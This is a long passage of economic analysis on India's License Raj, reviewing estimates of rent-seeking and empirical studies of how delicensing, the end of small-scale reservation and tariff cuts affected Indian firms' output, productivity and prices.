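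Mohammad and Whalley counted more kinds of controls, including those on labor, which Krueger's table for India left out, so the two estimates do not show that rent-seeking grew several times over between 1964 and 1980. If a factory worker earns 500 rupees a month in a protected job while equally skilled people outside earn 300, the worker receives a rent of 200 rupees. Krueger mentions minimum wages as one cause of such rents, which people may seek by giving up other work and remaining unemployed while they look for a better-paid job.

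The assumption that people spend as much competing for rents as the rents are worth is harder to accept for a total this large, because they would have had to devote labor and capital worth 30 to 45 percent of the country's output to the competition. Most Indians worked in farming and had little chance of obtaining a central government permit. Many rents also went to people whose position was secure. A worker who has held a protected job for 20 years and cannot be replaced still earns more than the market wage, but nobody has a reason to compete for that job anymore. The estimate is better evidence of how much income depended on controls than of how much India lost through rent-seeking.

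### Do people spend as much as the rent is worth?

Both estimates assume full dissipation, meaning that people spend as much pursuing a rent as it is worth. In *Rent-Seeking as Process* (2000), the economist Mushtaq Khan showed that this depends on how people win the rent. In the simplest case, each person's chance of winning equals their share of total spending. If the rent is $1,000 and people have already spent $400, one more dollar buys roughly a 1 in 400 chance, worth about $2.50. People will keep spending until the total reaches $1,000, when another dollar buys a chance worth only a dollar.

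This reasoning holds only if there are many small contestants. A large contestant stops spending sooner, because each extra dollar makes the dollars it has already spent less effective. If n equal contestants each choose the amount that is best for them, together they spend (n − 1)/n of the rent, which is half with two contestants and 90 percent with ten.

Depending on the rules, people competing for a rent may spend far less or far more than it is worth. Khan described a government that lets only five people apply for a $1,000 rent, charges them a dollar each and picks one at random, so they spend $5 in total. If the rent instead goes to the highest spender and the losers do not get their money back, ten people could each spend $990, almost ten times the rent's value in total. Khan doubted that this could happen repeatedly, because too many contestants would go bankrupt or start to collude.

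In India, quotas based on past imports kept new traders from competing for many import licenses. A manufacturer needed a factory to qualify for imported materials, and often needed an industrial license to build the factory. These barriers reduced competition for import licenses but gave firms more reason to compete for industrial licenses, such as those for polyester yarn.

Khan called this kind of response "secondary rent-seeking", in which people excluded by the rules spend money trying to change them. A government can keep the costs of rent-seeking down by limiting entry only if the excluded groups are too weak to fight back. In Khan's view, the military governments of Pakistan and Bangladesh failed to keep costs down this way, and rent-seeking there probably cost more than in democratic India in the 1970s.

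Connections can also reduce what firms spend competing for a license. If everyone knows that a license will go to the minister's cousin, other firms have no reason to apply, and the cousin may get it with a telephone call. The rent is just as large, but hardly anyone has spent anything to get it. Total spending is higher if firms have spent years entertaining ministers to become the favorite.

Firms probably spent well under the full value of the import rents on seeking them. If an agent or clerk in 1964 cost 5,000 rupees a year, more than ten times India's national income per head, using up Krueger's 10,271 million rupees of import rents on such staff would have taken about two million people working full time. No evidence suggests that firms employed anything like that number to pursue import licenses. They may have wasted much more on building factory capacity to qualify for more materials,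 but the industrial licensing rules restricted this too.

### Bribes and the competition for government posts

Unlike an unnecessary trading office, a bribe does not use up labor or materials. If a mill owner pays an official 10,000 rupees for a license, the official can spend the money on anything the mill owner could have bought. Khan therefore distinguished the amount spent on rent-seeking from its cost to society. Hiring a lobbyist has a cost to society because the lobbyist could have been doing other work. A bribe may cost society nothing, although it can reduce investment if the official buys jewelry with money the mill owner would have spent on machines.

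Krueger had anticipated this objection, arguing that bribes make government posts more attractive, so people compete for the posts instead. They stay in education longer to qualify, or remain unemployed while they try to get in. Suppose bribes make a post worth 1.5 lakh rupees more over a career than the best alternative, and each candidate gives up 15,000 rupees of earnings to prepare for the entrance examination. If candidates have equal chances and do not mind risk, up to ten people will compete for the post. Ten candidates would together give up 1.5 lakh rupees, the full value of the bribes.

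Her argument requires only that enough people choose their careers partly for the unofficial income. She did not claim that all officials took bribes, or that those who did would otherwise have left. Similarly, she answered the objection that most people find bribery distasteful by saying that competition requires only enough people who do not.

In *Interview with Anne O. Krueger* (Matthews 2025), Krueger described a dinner in Delhi at which her host asked ministers and their deputies how much they had taken illegally, and they answered. According to the excerpt on Econlib, one said he had taken only enough for his three daughters' dowries, which came to 12 million rupees. The dowries were themselves transfers between families, and the story, told decades later, does not show how hard anyone had competed for those positions.

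The competition for posts probably wasted less than the full value of the bribes. Degrees earned in the hope of a government job could be useful in other work, and many candidates wanted the salary, security and status of government service anyway. Officials might also pay their superiors for a lucrative post, which is another transfer. Krueger showed that economists cannot assume bribes waste no resources, but she did not measure how many people studied longer or stayed unemployed because of them.

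### Directly unproductive activities

In 1982 Jagdish Bhagwati, whose work with T. N. Srinivasan described India's import controls, introduced the term "directly unproductive, profit-seeking" (DUP) activities for ways of making money that produce no goods or services, either for consumers or for use in production. This category is wider than Krueger's model, which covers people who compete for licenses under an existing quota. It also includes lobbying the government to create or remove a quota, and smuggling goods to evade one.

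Many Indian licensing practices fit this category better than Krueger's model. Firms that persuaded officials to ban competing imports created a rent rather than competing for an existing one. Exporters who overstated the value of artificial silk exploited the rules of a subsidy scheme.

Bhagwati also showed that such activities do not always make a country poorer. Khan cites his example of lobbying that removes a harmful restriction, where the country may gain more from freer trade than it loses in the resources the lobbyists use. A campaign by Indian firms to end industrial licensing could likewise have been unproductive in Bhagwati's sense and still left the country better off.

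Rent-seeking can also help a country by taking resources away from something worse. Suppose a protected factory uses parts that India could have sold abroad for 120 rupees to make a product that it could have imported for 100. Each unit makes the country 20 rupees poorer, even if high Indian prices make it profitable for the factory. If the manager goes to Delhi to lobby for a license and the factory makes one fewer unit as a result, India saves 20 rupees. Krueger's model excludes this possibility because its rent-seekers come from farms, where they would have been paid what their work was worth. In India, some came from heavily protected industries, so their wages could overstate what the country lost when they left that work.

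### Later reassessments

Later research has not supported full dissipation as a general rule. *Empirical Evidence on Rent-Seeking Costs* (del Rosal, 2019) reviewed attempts to measure the cost of rent-seeking and concluded that economists should not assume full dissipation without further explanation. Studies that tested the assumption found that rent-seekers used up much less than the whole rent. Henderson notes that Krueger never tried to estimate what share of the Indian and Turkish rents had been used up. Tullock came to think, tentatively, that spending on rent-seeking in democracies was not very large.

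Khan went further and rejected calculating a country's rent-seeking costs from its total rents. He also thought that economists had paid too little attention to what the rents were for. In an index of perceived corruption for 1980–83, where 10 meant the least corrupt, India scored 5.3 and South Korea 5.7, yet South Korea's economy grew much faster. Khan argued that this was because South Korea's government could withdraw support from firms that failed to improve, while Indian firms could use political allies to keep theirs. The index is crude evidence, since it records the opinions of business people and leaves out lobbying and wasted factory capacity. But it suggests that differences in bribery alone cannot explain the gap in growth.

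Krueger still defended her main argument in 2024. She told Rajagopalan that one or two cases of corruption might be just transfers, but that once everyone sees the chance to gain, they spend time and resources competing for it. When Rajagopalan mentioned the 7.3 percent estimate, Krueger neither defended nor revised it. They also discussed India's high tariffs on cars, which protect local producers without creating a contest for licenses. Krueger thought that without the tariffs some Indian firms would have become successful exporters of cars and parts, though she acknowledged that "you can't see what isn't there". A year later she told Matthews that replacing imports with domestic production had probably halved growth rates. That claim goes well beyond her 1974 paper, and her table of rents cannot support it because the table measures only the value of permits in a single year.

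## Studies of delicensing and its effects on firms

The government removed the industrial license requirement from some industries years before others, which let economists study how firms behave without licenses.

### How the comparison works

The government delicensed industries mostly in two waves, in 1985 and 1991, and each wave applied to the whole country at once. Researchers can therefore compare industries freed in 1985 with those that still needed licenses, before and after the change, using a method called difference-in-differences.

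The government freed bicycle makers from licensing in 1985 but kept sugar under licensing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bicycle output rose from 100 to 130 between 1984 and 1990, while sugar output rose from 100 to 120. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all 30 points of growth in bicycles to delicensing. Subtracting sugar's growth removes the effect of whatever helped both industries, such as a growing economy, and leaves 10 points.

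Subtracting sugar's growth from that of bicycles isolates the effect of delicensing only if both industries would have grown equally fast had they stayed licensed. This assumption would fail if ministers had first freed the industries with better prospects, or if bicycle makers had postponed investment because they knew a reform was coming. Anticipation is the smaller concern, because Rajiv Gandhi came to power suddenly after his mother's assassination in 1984, and the 1991 reform followed a balance-of-payments crisis.

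Delicensing one industry can also affect the industry used for comparison. If bicycle makers hire workers whom sugar mills would have employed, sugar output falls and the comparison overstates the gain to bicycles. Other spillovers have the opposite effect. *Bottlenecks versus ripple effects* (Balasundharam 2018) found that when firm-size limits on certain products ended in the 2000s, productivity also rose in the markets that supplied those products or bought them. A researcher who treated these linked markets as unaffected would underestimate the reform's effect.

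Even a valid comparison of delicensed and licensed industries shows only how they did relative to each other, not how much delicensing added to Indian industry as a whole. The comparison is also harder to make after 1991, because the few industries still licensed, such as cigarettes and defense equipment, were unusual.

### Factories and output in 16 states

*The Unequal Effects of Liberalization* (Aghion, Burgess and colleagues, 2008) examines whether delicensing had the same effect in every state. It uses the government's Annual Survey of Industries for 1980 to 1997, which covers registered factories, meaning those with more than 10 workers and electric power or more than 20 workers without it. Each of the 18,324 observations is one industry in one state in one year. The sample covers the 16 main states, with an average of 64 industries in each, and includes an industry in a state only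 if it has data there for all 18 years.

Researchers used official press notes and notifications to record when the government removed each industry's license requirement. The government had delicensed 37 percent of the industries by the end of 1985 and 91 percent by 1997.

On average, delicensing raised the number of factories by about 6 percent. This is a net figure, since the survey did not record openings and closures separately. Some of the additional factories may have been existing workshops that had grown large enough to register. Output rose by about 3 percent, with a margin of error of 8 points either way, so the true effect could have been anything from a fall of about 5 percent to a rise of about 11 percent.

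The average effect is small, but the effects differ greatly between states. Compared with industries that kept their licenses, output in delicensed industries rose in nine states and fell in seven. Aghion and colleagues thought that labor law might explain the difference. India's Industrial Disputes Act of 1947 sets out how employers and workers settle disputes, and states can amend it. Aghion and colleagues scored each state on its amendments, using the method of Besley and Burgess (2003) in *Can Labor Regulation Hinder Economic Performance*. An amendment that favors workers scores 1, one that favors employers scores −1, and a neutral one scores 0. A state's score is the running total of its yearly results since 1947.

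West Bengal had the most pro-worker score, which rose from 2 to 4 between 1980 and 1997. Andhra Pradesh had the most pro-employer score, which moved from −2 to −3. Six states stayed at zero throughout.

Aghion and colleagues then estimated this equation:

log output = state-industry effect + industry-year effect + state-year effect + θ × (delicensed × labor score)

The state-industry effect controls for lasting advantages, such as iron ore near a steelworks. The industry-year effect removes anything that happened to an industry across India in a given year, and the state-year effect does the same for a whole state. The coefficient θ then measures how much a state's labor score changed the effect of delicensing.

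The estimate of θ was −0.054, with a standard error of 0.024, so each extra pro-worker point went with about 5 percent less output after delicensing. An industry with the same output in two states before delicensing would end up about 10 percent smaller in a state scoring 1 than in a state scoring −1. Employment and investment followed nearly the same pattern.

They estimated what each state's output would have been in 1997 if delicensing had affected every state equally. Actual output was about 10 percent above this level in Andhra Pradesh and Tamil Nadu, 9 percent below it in Maharashtra and 18 percent below it in West Bengal. The industry-year effect absorbs whatever delicensing did to an industry nationally, so the equation can only measure differences between states in the effect of delicensing. The figures therefore do not show that delicensing cut West Bengal's output by 18 percent.

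This feature also protects the state comparison from one kind of bias. If ministers freed the most promising industries first, the industry-year effect would absorb that too, unless the industries were promising only in pro-employer states. The estimates of average effects on factories and output lack this protection, so Aghion and colleagues checked whether industries freed earlier had grown faster between 1980 and 1984. They found no relationship. They called this "a crude check", and past growth is an imperfect guide to the prospects ministers saw.

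Another test randomly assigned delicensing dates to industries 100 times. Seven of the random sets gave a result at least as strong as the real dates did, which makes the finding somewhat less secure than its standard error suggests.

The 1991 reforms also cut tariffs and admitted more foreign investment. Controlling for both left the result almost unchanged, at −0.059. But tariff rates do not measure import licensing, which the government began to dismantle in the same month that it delicensed most industries. If easier access to foreign materials helped newly delicensed industries more in pro-employer states, the estimated effect of delicensing would include part of that gain.

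State-industries with high output per worker also seemed to gain far more from delicensing than those with low output per worker. The method exaggerates this difference because Aghion and colleagues ranked the state-industries again each year, so one whose output jumped would tend to move up the ranking.

### The dispute over the labor law scores

Critics consider the labor law scores badly flawed. Bhattacharjea (2006) began the dispute with *Labour Market Regulation and Industrial Performance in India*, a review of the research. According to a summary of the criticisms in INET's *The Bogus Paper That Gutted Workers' Rights*, Besley and Burgess misread some amendments, misdated others and gave the same score to changes of very different importance.

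In 1973 Gujarat introduced a fine of 50 rupees, plus up to 50 rupees a day, for employers who failed to nominate representatives to councils within their firms. Besley and Burgess scored this as 1 in their *Labour Regulation Economic Performance Data Appendix*, the same score a law that made it nearly impossible to dismiss anyone would have received. The fine helped put Gujarat in the pro-worker group.

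The scores also leave out other labor laws and the courts. Bhattacharjea, in *The Effects of Employment Protection Legislation on Indian Manufacturing*, described how court judgments made job protection differ between states, whatever amendments they had passed. In *Labour Market Flexibility in Indian Industry*, Bhattacharjea (2019) wrote that later researchers had misread the scores as a measure of how freely firms could adjust their workforce, and that the studies were difficult to repeat with a corrected index. Indian industry had meanwhile become more flexible in practice without any change in the law. Bhattacharjea (2021) repeated the main criticisms in *Labour market flexibility in Indian manufacturing*.

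The dispute is partly political. The economist Servaas Storm accuses researchers of supplying evidence for governments that already wanted to weaken labor protection. This may explain why the dispute is so heated, but the coding errors matter regardless of anyone's motives.

Gupta, Hasan and Kumar (2022), in a paper written around 2009 and posted later, studied delicensing again while taking the criticisms of the scores into account. They also considered whether poor infrastructure and cumbersome state rules on business had held back manufacturing. For instance, a state with a pro-worker score might have gained little from delicensing because of power cuts.

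In the original study, Aghion and colleagues repeated their analysis 16 times, leaving out a different state each time, and the result stayed statistically significant. Gujarat's score alone therefore cannot explain the result, although errors in several states' scores together still could. They also used each state's score from 1980, before any industry was freed from licensing, in case states had changed their laws in response to growth. This gave a similar but less certain estimate of −0.062.

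Finally, they predicted each state's score from its unionization before 1977 and its colonial system of land ownership. Using the predicted scores, they got an estimate of −0.068. This method reduces the distortion from random coding errors. But strong unions could have deterred investors directly, in which case the estimated effect of labor law would include the effect of the unions.

The dispute does not affect the 6 percent rise in the number of factories or the finding that output rose in some states and fell in others, because those estimates do not use the scores. The evidence that states responded differently to delicensing is therefore stronger than the evidence that labor law was the reason.

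### Freer entry and freer expansion after 1985

Freer expansion makes the average factory larger, while freer entry makes it smaller by increasing competition. A study of average size alone could find no change even if both effects were large.

Chari used timing to separate the effect of letting existing factories expand from the effect of letting new ones enter (*Identifying the Aggregate Productivity Effects of Entry and Size Restrictions*, 2009; published in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, 2011). An existing factory can add a shift or a machine fairly quickly, while a new one takes years to plan and build. Chari therefore attributed changes in factory size in the first three years after the 1985 reform to freer expansion, and used later changes to estimate the effect of freer entry.

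The data came from the same government survey, for two years before the reform and two after it, ending in 1990–91. Of the 211 industries covered, the government had completely delicensed 41, or 19 percent, about half the share that Aghion and colleagues recorded for 1985. Aghion and colleagues used broader industries and counted each as delicensed even if the government had delicensed only part of it. Their delicensed group therefore included firms that still needed licenses, which may be one reason they found a weaker effect on output.

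Between 1985 and 1988, output grew about 30 percent more in the delicensed industries than in the others, though this estimate is imprecise. The number of factories changed by about the same amount in both groups. From 1988 to 1991, the number of factories grew about 36 percent more in the delicensed industries. This fits Chari's assumption that existing firms expanded before new ones entered.

Chari then built a model to turn these changes into an estimate of productivity. Each firm has its own production cost per unit, x, and sells at the market price, p. Licensing adds a cost that rises with output, so that making one more unit costs x + λy, where y is the firm's output and λ measures how severely licensing penalizes size. The firm expands until this cost equals the price, which gives:

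y = (p − x) ÷ λ

Suppose the price is 100 rupees and λ is 2. A firm with a production cost of 60 makes 20 units, and one with a cost of 90 makes 5. If a reform cuts λ to 1, both firms want to make more, and the extra supply pushes the price down, say to 88. The efficient firm now makes 28 units, and the inefficient one closes because its cost is above the price. Lowering the cost of entering the industry attracts new firms, which reduces the price further and drives out more of the inefficient firms.

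Chari fitted this model to the survey and estimated that delicensing reduced the penalty on size by about a fifth and the cost of entry by about half. (The study gives 70 percent for entry, but this is a difference in logarithms.) Productivity in the freed industries rose by about 22 percent compared with the others. Freer entry accounted for 15 to 16 percentage points of this and freer expansion for 5 to 6. The abstract of the 2009 draft mistakenly swaps these two shares.

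The 22 percent productivity gain is much less certain than it looks. In Chari's equations, the gain equals the fall in the penalty on size minus the growth in average factory size, both in logarithms. If factories had grown by as much as the penalty fell, the price would not have changed and no inefficient firm would have had to close. Chari set the growth in size from 1985 to 1991 to zero, but the estimate was 3 percent, with a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. That uncertainty alone is consistent with a gain of anywhere from roughly zero to more than 40 percent.

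The government also relaxed the rules for industries that still required licenses. It tripled the investment limit below which new projects needed no license and let factories expand capacity by up to 49 percent without permission, up from 25 percent. Chari's estimate therefore covers only the additional effect of removing the license requirement altogether. It also leaves out any benefit to customers from weaker monopolies, because Chari assumes that no firm can influence the price.

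More direct evidence shows workers moving to more productive factories. In the delicensed industries, the tendency of factories with more workers to have higher output per worker tripled between 1985 and 1988 and then stayed level, while in other industries it barely changed. But taken literally, this increase would have nearly doubled output per worker in three years, and Chari described the measure as only indicative.

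The cost of entry in this model includes bribes and the time spent applying, so it comes closer than the other estimates to the rent-seeking that Krueger described. But Chari inferred it from factory sizes, and the model cannot separate a bribe from a lobbyist's salary or a year's delay. Chari had no data on bribery, nor did Aghion and colleagues or the researchers who later studied the 1991 reform and small-scale reservation. Their results are equally compatible with a sharp fall in bribery after delicensing and with officials collecting the same money for import licenses or other permits that firms still needed.

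### New firms and large incumbents after 1991

Alfaro and Chari (2013), in *Deregulation, Misallocation, and Size*, studied the 1991 reform using company accounts from 1989 to 2005. (Anusha Chari and A. V. Chari are different economists.) The accounts came from Prowess, a private database of Indian companies, which allowed them to follow the same firm from year to year, unlike the factory surveys available at the time.

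About 4,800 new firms entered the market by 2005. In the average industry, the new firms' share of sales rose from almost nothing to 11 percent, while firms from before the reform still had 84 percent. Alfaro and Chari observed few of the old firms going out of business. They cited a World Bank estimate that 4 in 10,000 Indian firms went bankrupt each year, compared with 350 in 10,000 in the United States. Firms could now enter an industry freely, but liquidating a failed company was still slow and difficult.

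One study compared firms in delicensed industries with firms in industries that kept licensing. Among firms that existed before the reform, delicensing had reduced sales by 1995 to about 11 percent below what they would otherwise have been. Since the economy was growing quickly, many of these firms probably grew more slowly instead of shrinking.

The effect of delicensing varied with firm size. Alfaro and Chari ranked all firms, including new ones, by sales and estimated the effect at different points in the ranking. Sales were about 8 percent lower at the median and 6 percent lower at the 90th percentile, but 17 percent higher at the 95th. The largest old firms grew while those in the middle lost ground. *Deregulation, Misallocation, and Size* (Alfaro and Chari 2014), the final version of the study, calls this the "shrinking middle". Sales were also 19 percent higher at the 5th percentile,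 which is harder to explain because an influx of small firms should have lowered that figure.

The growth of the largest incumbents is consistent with their having been held back by the strict limits that the biggest business houses had faced since 1970. The study cannot show whether they grew because they were more efficient or because they still had better access to credit and officials.

The evidence that delicensing broke up concentrated industries is weak. Alfaro and Chari measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is 1 if a single firm makes all the sales and close to zero if many small firms share them. The index fell from 0.28 to 0.21 in the delicensed industries, but it also fell from 0.37 to 0.27 in those that remained licensed. Their estimate of the effect of delicensing on the index was not statistically significant.

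They also estimated how much India gained as labor and capital moved to more productive firms, using the sales of American firms as a benchmark for an undistorted economy. The gain averaged 1.4 percent a year from 1991 to 2005 in delicensed industries and 1.3 percent in the others. This small difference gives little reason to credit delicensing with the gain.

Prowess mainly covers larger companies, so even the firms the study calls "small" are bigger than workshops. A firm can also leave the database without closing, for example by declining to share its accounts. Because the data begin in 1989, Alfaro and Chari could compare the two groups' growth rates over only a short period before the reform. They found no difference. The choice of industries also seems to have had little to do with growth prospects, since the government kept licensing for alcoholic drinks but not for other beverages.

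### The end of small-scale reservation

Small-scale reservation outlasted most industrial licensing. In 2000, 26 percent of the registered factories in the government survey still made at least one product that larger firms could not freely produce. A small producer could then have at most 10 million rupees of plant and machinery. The government removed most products from the list in batches between 2002 and 2008, so researchers could make the same kind of before-and-after comparison.

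*In With the Big, Out With the Small* (Martin, Nataraj and Harrison, 2017) used newly released survey identifiers to follow individual factories from 2000 to 2007. By then the government had completed most delicensing and the main tariff cuts, so other reforms were less likely to distort the results than in 1985 or 1991.

The average factory's employment did not change significantly when the government removed its product from the list. But outcomes differed greatly between factories above and below the old limit, and between existing producers and those that took up the product after the change.

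| Type of factory | Change in employment | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Existing producer, below the limit | −6% | −6% |
| Existing producer, above the limit | +4% | +5% |
| New producer, below the limit | +2% (not significant) | +27% |
| New producer, above the limit | +14% | +17% |

The existing producers above the limit had mostly made the product before the government reserved it, or had outgrown the limit later. They could stay in business but not raise their output. Among existing producers, those just below the limit increased their investment most. They had evidently been holding back because they would have lost the right to expand once they exceeded the limit. Reservation had therefore protected many small producers but discouraged the more successful ones from growing.

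New producers may have been growing quickly anyway, which would exaggerate the effect of the reform. Martin and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing them with factories that switched to other products, and the results hardly changed. The committee choosing which products to free had also picked some because of recent innovation, so demand for them might already have been changing. But employment and output had not followed unusual trends before the government freed a product, and when the researchers assigned the reform to random products in their analysis, they mostly found no effect.

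For each freed product, total employment rose by about 50 percent and the number of factories making it by nearly 15 percent. Many of these workers had probably just moved from making something else, so the figures do not show how many jobs the reform created. To get closer to an answer, Martin and colleagues compared 339 districts. They measured each district's exposure to the reform as:

exposure = workers in 2000 making products that were later freed ÷ all factory workers in 2000

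The average exposure was 0.076, or 76 workers in every 1,000. Multiplying this by the estimate of 0.785 gives a 6 percent rise in district employment by 2007.

Some of this gain may have come from losses in nearby districts. In the same analysis, districts did worse when their neighbors were more exposed, though the effect was significant only for output, not employment. For a district with average exposure and equally exposed neighbors, the combined estimates imply that employment rose only about 2.5 percent and output fell slightly. The estimates for neighbors are imprecise, but they suggest 6 percent is more like an upper estimate of the national gain in factory jobs.

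García-Santana and Pijoan-Mas (2014), in *The Reservation Laws in India and the Misallocation of Production Factors*, used an economic model to predict that ending reservation would raise manufacturing output per worker by 6.8 percent. The prediction and the 6 percent rise found by Martin and colleagues do not confirm each other, although Martin and colleagues noted how close the figures were. Their 6 percent was a rise in the number of workers, and they found no clear change in output per worker across districts.

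In the district results, the new jobs came mainly outside the pro-employer states, which Martin and colleagues identified using Besley and Burgess's scores. They suggested that reservation had been more restrictive in the other states. Delicensing, by contrast, had favored the pro-employer states. A pro-worker score therefore did not always mean that a state gained less from deregulation.

Unlike Aghion and colleagues, Martin and colleagues also looked at unregistered workshops, which employ many of India's poorest manufacturing workers. If small factories had pushed their workers into these workshops, employment there should have grown most in the districts with the greatest exposure. Surveys from 2000 and 2005 showed no such increase. The estimated effect was negative, which would fit workers moving from workshops into registered factories, but it was too imprecise to show that they did.

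## Studies of firms after import controls were lifted

The government ended import licensing over ten years, starting with the goods that factories used and finishing with the goods that households bought. Economists used this order, along with large differences in tariff cuts between industries, to study what firms did once they could buy foreign materials and machines more freely.

### The order in which import licensing ended

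Irwin (2025) reports in *Dismantling the License Raj* that in 1991 the Chief Controller of Imports and Exports still had about 3,000 staff, who handled around 200,000 applications a year for import licenses and export subsidies. That July the government began giving exporters "Exim scrips", which carried the right to import restricted goods worth 30 percent of their exports, or 40 percent for some products. Exporters could legally sell the scrips, unlike the older actual user licenses, so a factory that exported nothing could buy the right to import a restricted component instead of applying for a license. In March 1992 the government replaced the scrips with a partly free market in foreign currency, and a year later it moved to a single market exchange rate.

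The government also replaced its 26 import licensing lists with a single "negative list", and firms could import anything not on it without a license. In April 1992 the government shortened the list considerably, which freed most machinery, materials and components, but consumer goods largely stayed under control. By 1996 firms could import 93 percent of product lines in basic industries without a license, compared with 34 percent in industries making non-durable consumer goods.

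Irwin quotes an explanation from Montek Singh Ahluwalia, an official who helped design the reforms. Few Indian firms made machinery and components, and the rest of industry welcomed better access to imported ones. Far more firms made consumer goods, partly because of small-scale reservation, so freeing those imports would have upset more producers.

In 1997 the United States, the European Union and others brought a case against the remaining restrictions at the World Trade Organization. India argued that it needed them to protect its balance of payments. A panel rejected this argument in 1999 because India by then had ample foreign currency, and the organization's Appellate Body agreed. By April 2001 the government had lifted the restrictions on the last 715 of the 2,714 tariff lines (categories of goods in the customs schedule) they had covered. It also used extra duties to slow imports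 of consumer goods.

### Comparing industries by their tariff cuts

Most studies measure tariffs because tariff rates are available for thousands of products, while researchers had no equally detailed record of import licensing before the reform. The average industry's tariff fell from 97 percent in 1989 to 43 percent in 1996, and the industries with the highest tariffs received the largest cuts. Researchers could compare firms in industries with large cuts to firms in industries with small ones.

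They also calculated an "input tariff" for each industry, the average tariff on the things it buys, weighted by how much of each it uses. Suppose an industry spends a quarter of the value of its output on an input with a 10 percent tariff and three-quarters on one with a 20 percent tariff. Its input tariff is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 20, or 17.5 percent. The separate measure matters because cutting the tariff on shirts exposes shirt makers to foreign competition, while cutting the tariff on dye lowers their costs.

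Comparing industries with larger and smaller tariff cuts would mislead if ministers had protected struggling industries by cutting their tariffs less. Topalova and Khandelwal (2011), in *Trade Liberalization and Firm Productivity*, checked for this. Tariff cuts up to 1997 had no clear relationship with an industry's output, factory size, capital per worker or growth in the 1980s, although cuts in input tariffs were linked to wages. After 1997 less productive industries tended to keep higher tariffs, so the main studies stop in 1996 or 1997.

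Topalova and Khandelwal described the early cuts as imposed from outside through the conditions of the International Monetary Fund's loan. Irwin argues that Indian officials designed the reforms themselves, and reports that finance minister Manmohan Singh lost sleep over which tariff cuts might hurt domestic industries. If Singh cut tariffs less for industries with poor prospects, the studies would exaggerate the benefits of lower tariffs. The tests make this less likely, but they rely on past performance, and officials may have known more about an industry's prospects than its past performance showed.

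The three main studies use largely the same tariff data and the same company database, Prowess, which covers mostly larger companies and was also used in the study of delicensing after 1991. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent.

### New inputs and new products

India's imports of materials, components and machinery rose by 227 percent between 1987 and 2000, after adjusting for inflation. About two-thirds of this growth came from products that India had not imported in 1987. Imports of consumer goods rose by 90 percent, and new products made up 37 percent of that growth.

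Goldberg, Khandelwal and colleagues (2010), in *Imported Intermediate Inputs and Domestic Product Growth*, asked whether access to foreign inputs led Indian firms to make new products. Company law required firms to report their output of each product, so the researchers could count the products of 2,927 manufacturers between 1989 and 1997. The average firm's number of products grew by 25 percent over that period, and firms rarely dropped a product.

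They estimated this equation:

log number of products = firm effect + year effect + β × input tariff

The firm and year effects serve the same purpose as the state and industry effects in the delicensing equation. The estimate of β was −0.323, so a cut of 10 percentage points in input tariffs was associated with about 3.2 percent more products per firm. Input tariffs fell by an average of 24 percentage points, which implies a 7.7 percent increase in products per firm, or 31 percent of the growth in firms' product ranges.

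The result hardly changed when Goldberg and colleagues controlled for tariffs on the firms' own products, the delicensing of production and the opening to foreign investment. When they compared only the first and last years, the estimate was almost the same size but no longer statistically significant.

Lower tariffs could have helped firms by making familiar inputs cheaper or by bringing in new ones. To separate these effects, Goldberg and colleagues built a price index for inputs that India already imported and a "variety index" for new ones. They treated the same product from two countries as two varieties, so German steel counted as new even if India already bought Japanese steel. The variety index falls as spending on new varieties grows, and it falls further when older varieties are poor substitutes for them.

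Counting the new varieties lowered the price index for imported inputs by a further 38 percent between 1989 and 1997. The researchers estimated that greater variety expanded the average firm's product range by 3.4 percent, a little under half of the 7.7 percent. The estimate behind this figure was not statistically significant, although several alternative versions were. Prowess also had no reliable record of which inputs each firm imported. The evidence that tariff cuts led to new products is therefore stronger than the evidence that new inputs, rather than cheaper ones, were the main reason.

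### Productivity: competition and better inputs

Topalova and Khandelwal studied total factor productivity, or output per unit of all inputs combined, in about 4,100 companies from 1989 to 1996. They estimated the effects of the two kinds of tariff together.

| | Tariffs on firms' own products | Tariffs on their inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Average cut, 1989–96 | 54 points | 22 points |
| Productivity gain from a 10-point cut | 0.32% | 4.8% |
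| Gain implied by the average cut | 1.7% | 10.6% |

Better access to inputs seems to have mattered far more than competition. But the estimates imply a total gain of about 12 percent, and productivity rose by only 8 percent. Something else may have held productivity down, or the estimates may be too high. Among companies with data for every year, a 10-point cut in input tariffs raised productivity by 2.8 percent rather than 4.8 percent, which was still several times the effect of a cut in tariffs on the companies' own products.

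Competition may have mattered more for small firms, which the Prowess database leaves out. Nataraj (2011), in *The Impact of Trade Liberalization on Productivity*, used surveys representing all Indian manufacturing and found that lower tariffs on final goods raised the average productivity of small, informal firms, which provided 80 percent of manufacturing jobs.

Less productive firms could also have lost customers to more productive ones, which would raise overall productivity even if no firm improved. Harrison, Martin and Nataraj (2011) found that such shifts were important among registered firms just after 1991. Over 1985 to 2004, however, most of the gain came from a rise in the average firm's productivity, which they linked to the trade reforms.

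Topalova and Khandelwal measured output by sales revenue, adjusted for average prices in each industry. A firm that makes the same goods from the same inputs as its competitors but charges more therefore looks more productive. Researchers needed the prices of individual products to tell efficiency from higher profit margins.

### How much of the saving reached buyers

In *Prices, Markups, and Trade Reform* (2016), De Loecker, Goldberg and colleagues could calculate product prices because many companies reported both the quantity and the sales value of each product. Their sample covered 1,400 products and about 2,000 firms in an average year.

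Accounts do not show marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, so they had to estimate it. They began with the markup, the ratio of price to marginal cost:

markup = percentage rise in output from 1 percent more materials ÷ materials' share of sales revenue

Suppose using 1 percent more materials raises a factory's output by 0.75 percent, and materials cost 60 percent of its sales. The markup is 0.75 ÷ 0.60, or 1.25. If the product sells for 125 rupees, its marginal cost is 100 rupees.

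The trade reform lowered marginal costs by 31 percent on average, mainly through cheaper inputs, but it lowered prices by only 18 percent because markups rose by 13 percent. These figures are differences in logarithms, so the fall in costs equals the fall in prices plus the rise in markups. A product that cost 100 rupees to make and sold for 125 before the reform would afterward cost about 73 and sell for about 104. Buyers would save about 21 rupees, but the price would have fallen to about 92 if the firm had kept its old markup.

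Competition from imports limited the rise in markups, especially at firms whose markups had been very high. The prices were measured at the factory gate, so shoppers may have saved less if wholesalers and retailers kept part of the savings. But firms whose markups rose more were also more likely to introduce new products, which may have benefited buyers later.

The method assumes that firms can buy as much material as they want at a given price, which many could not do under import licensing. A mill that was short of dye might have been willing to pay double the official price for another kilogram, but its accounts would show only the official price. The estimates may therefore understate how high costs were before the reform and how much they fell.

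### Licenses or tariffs?

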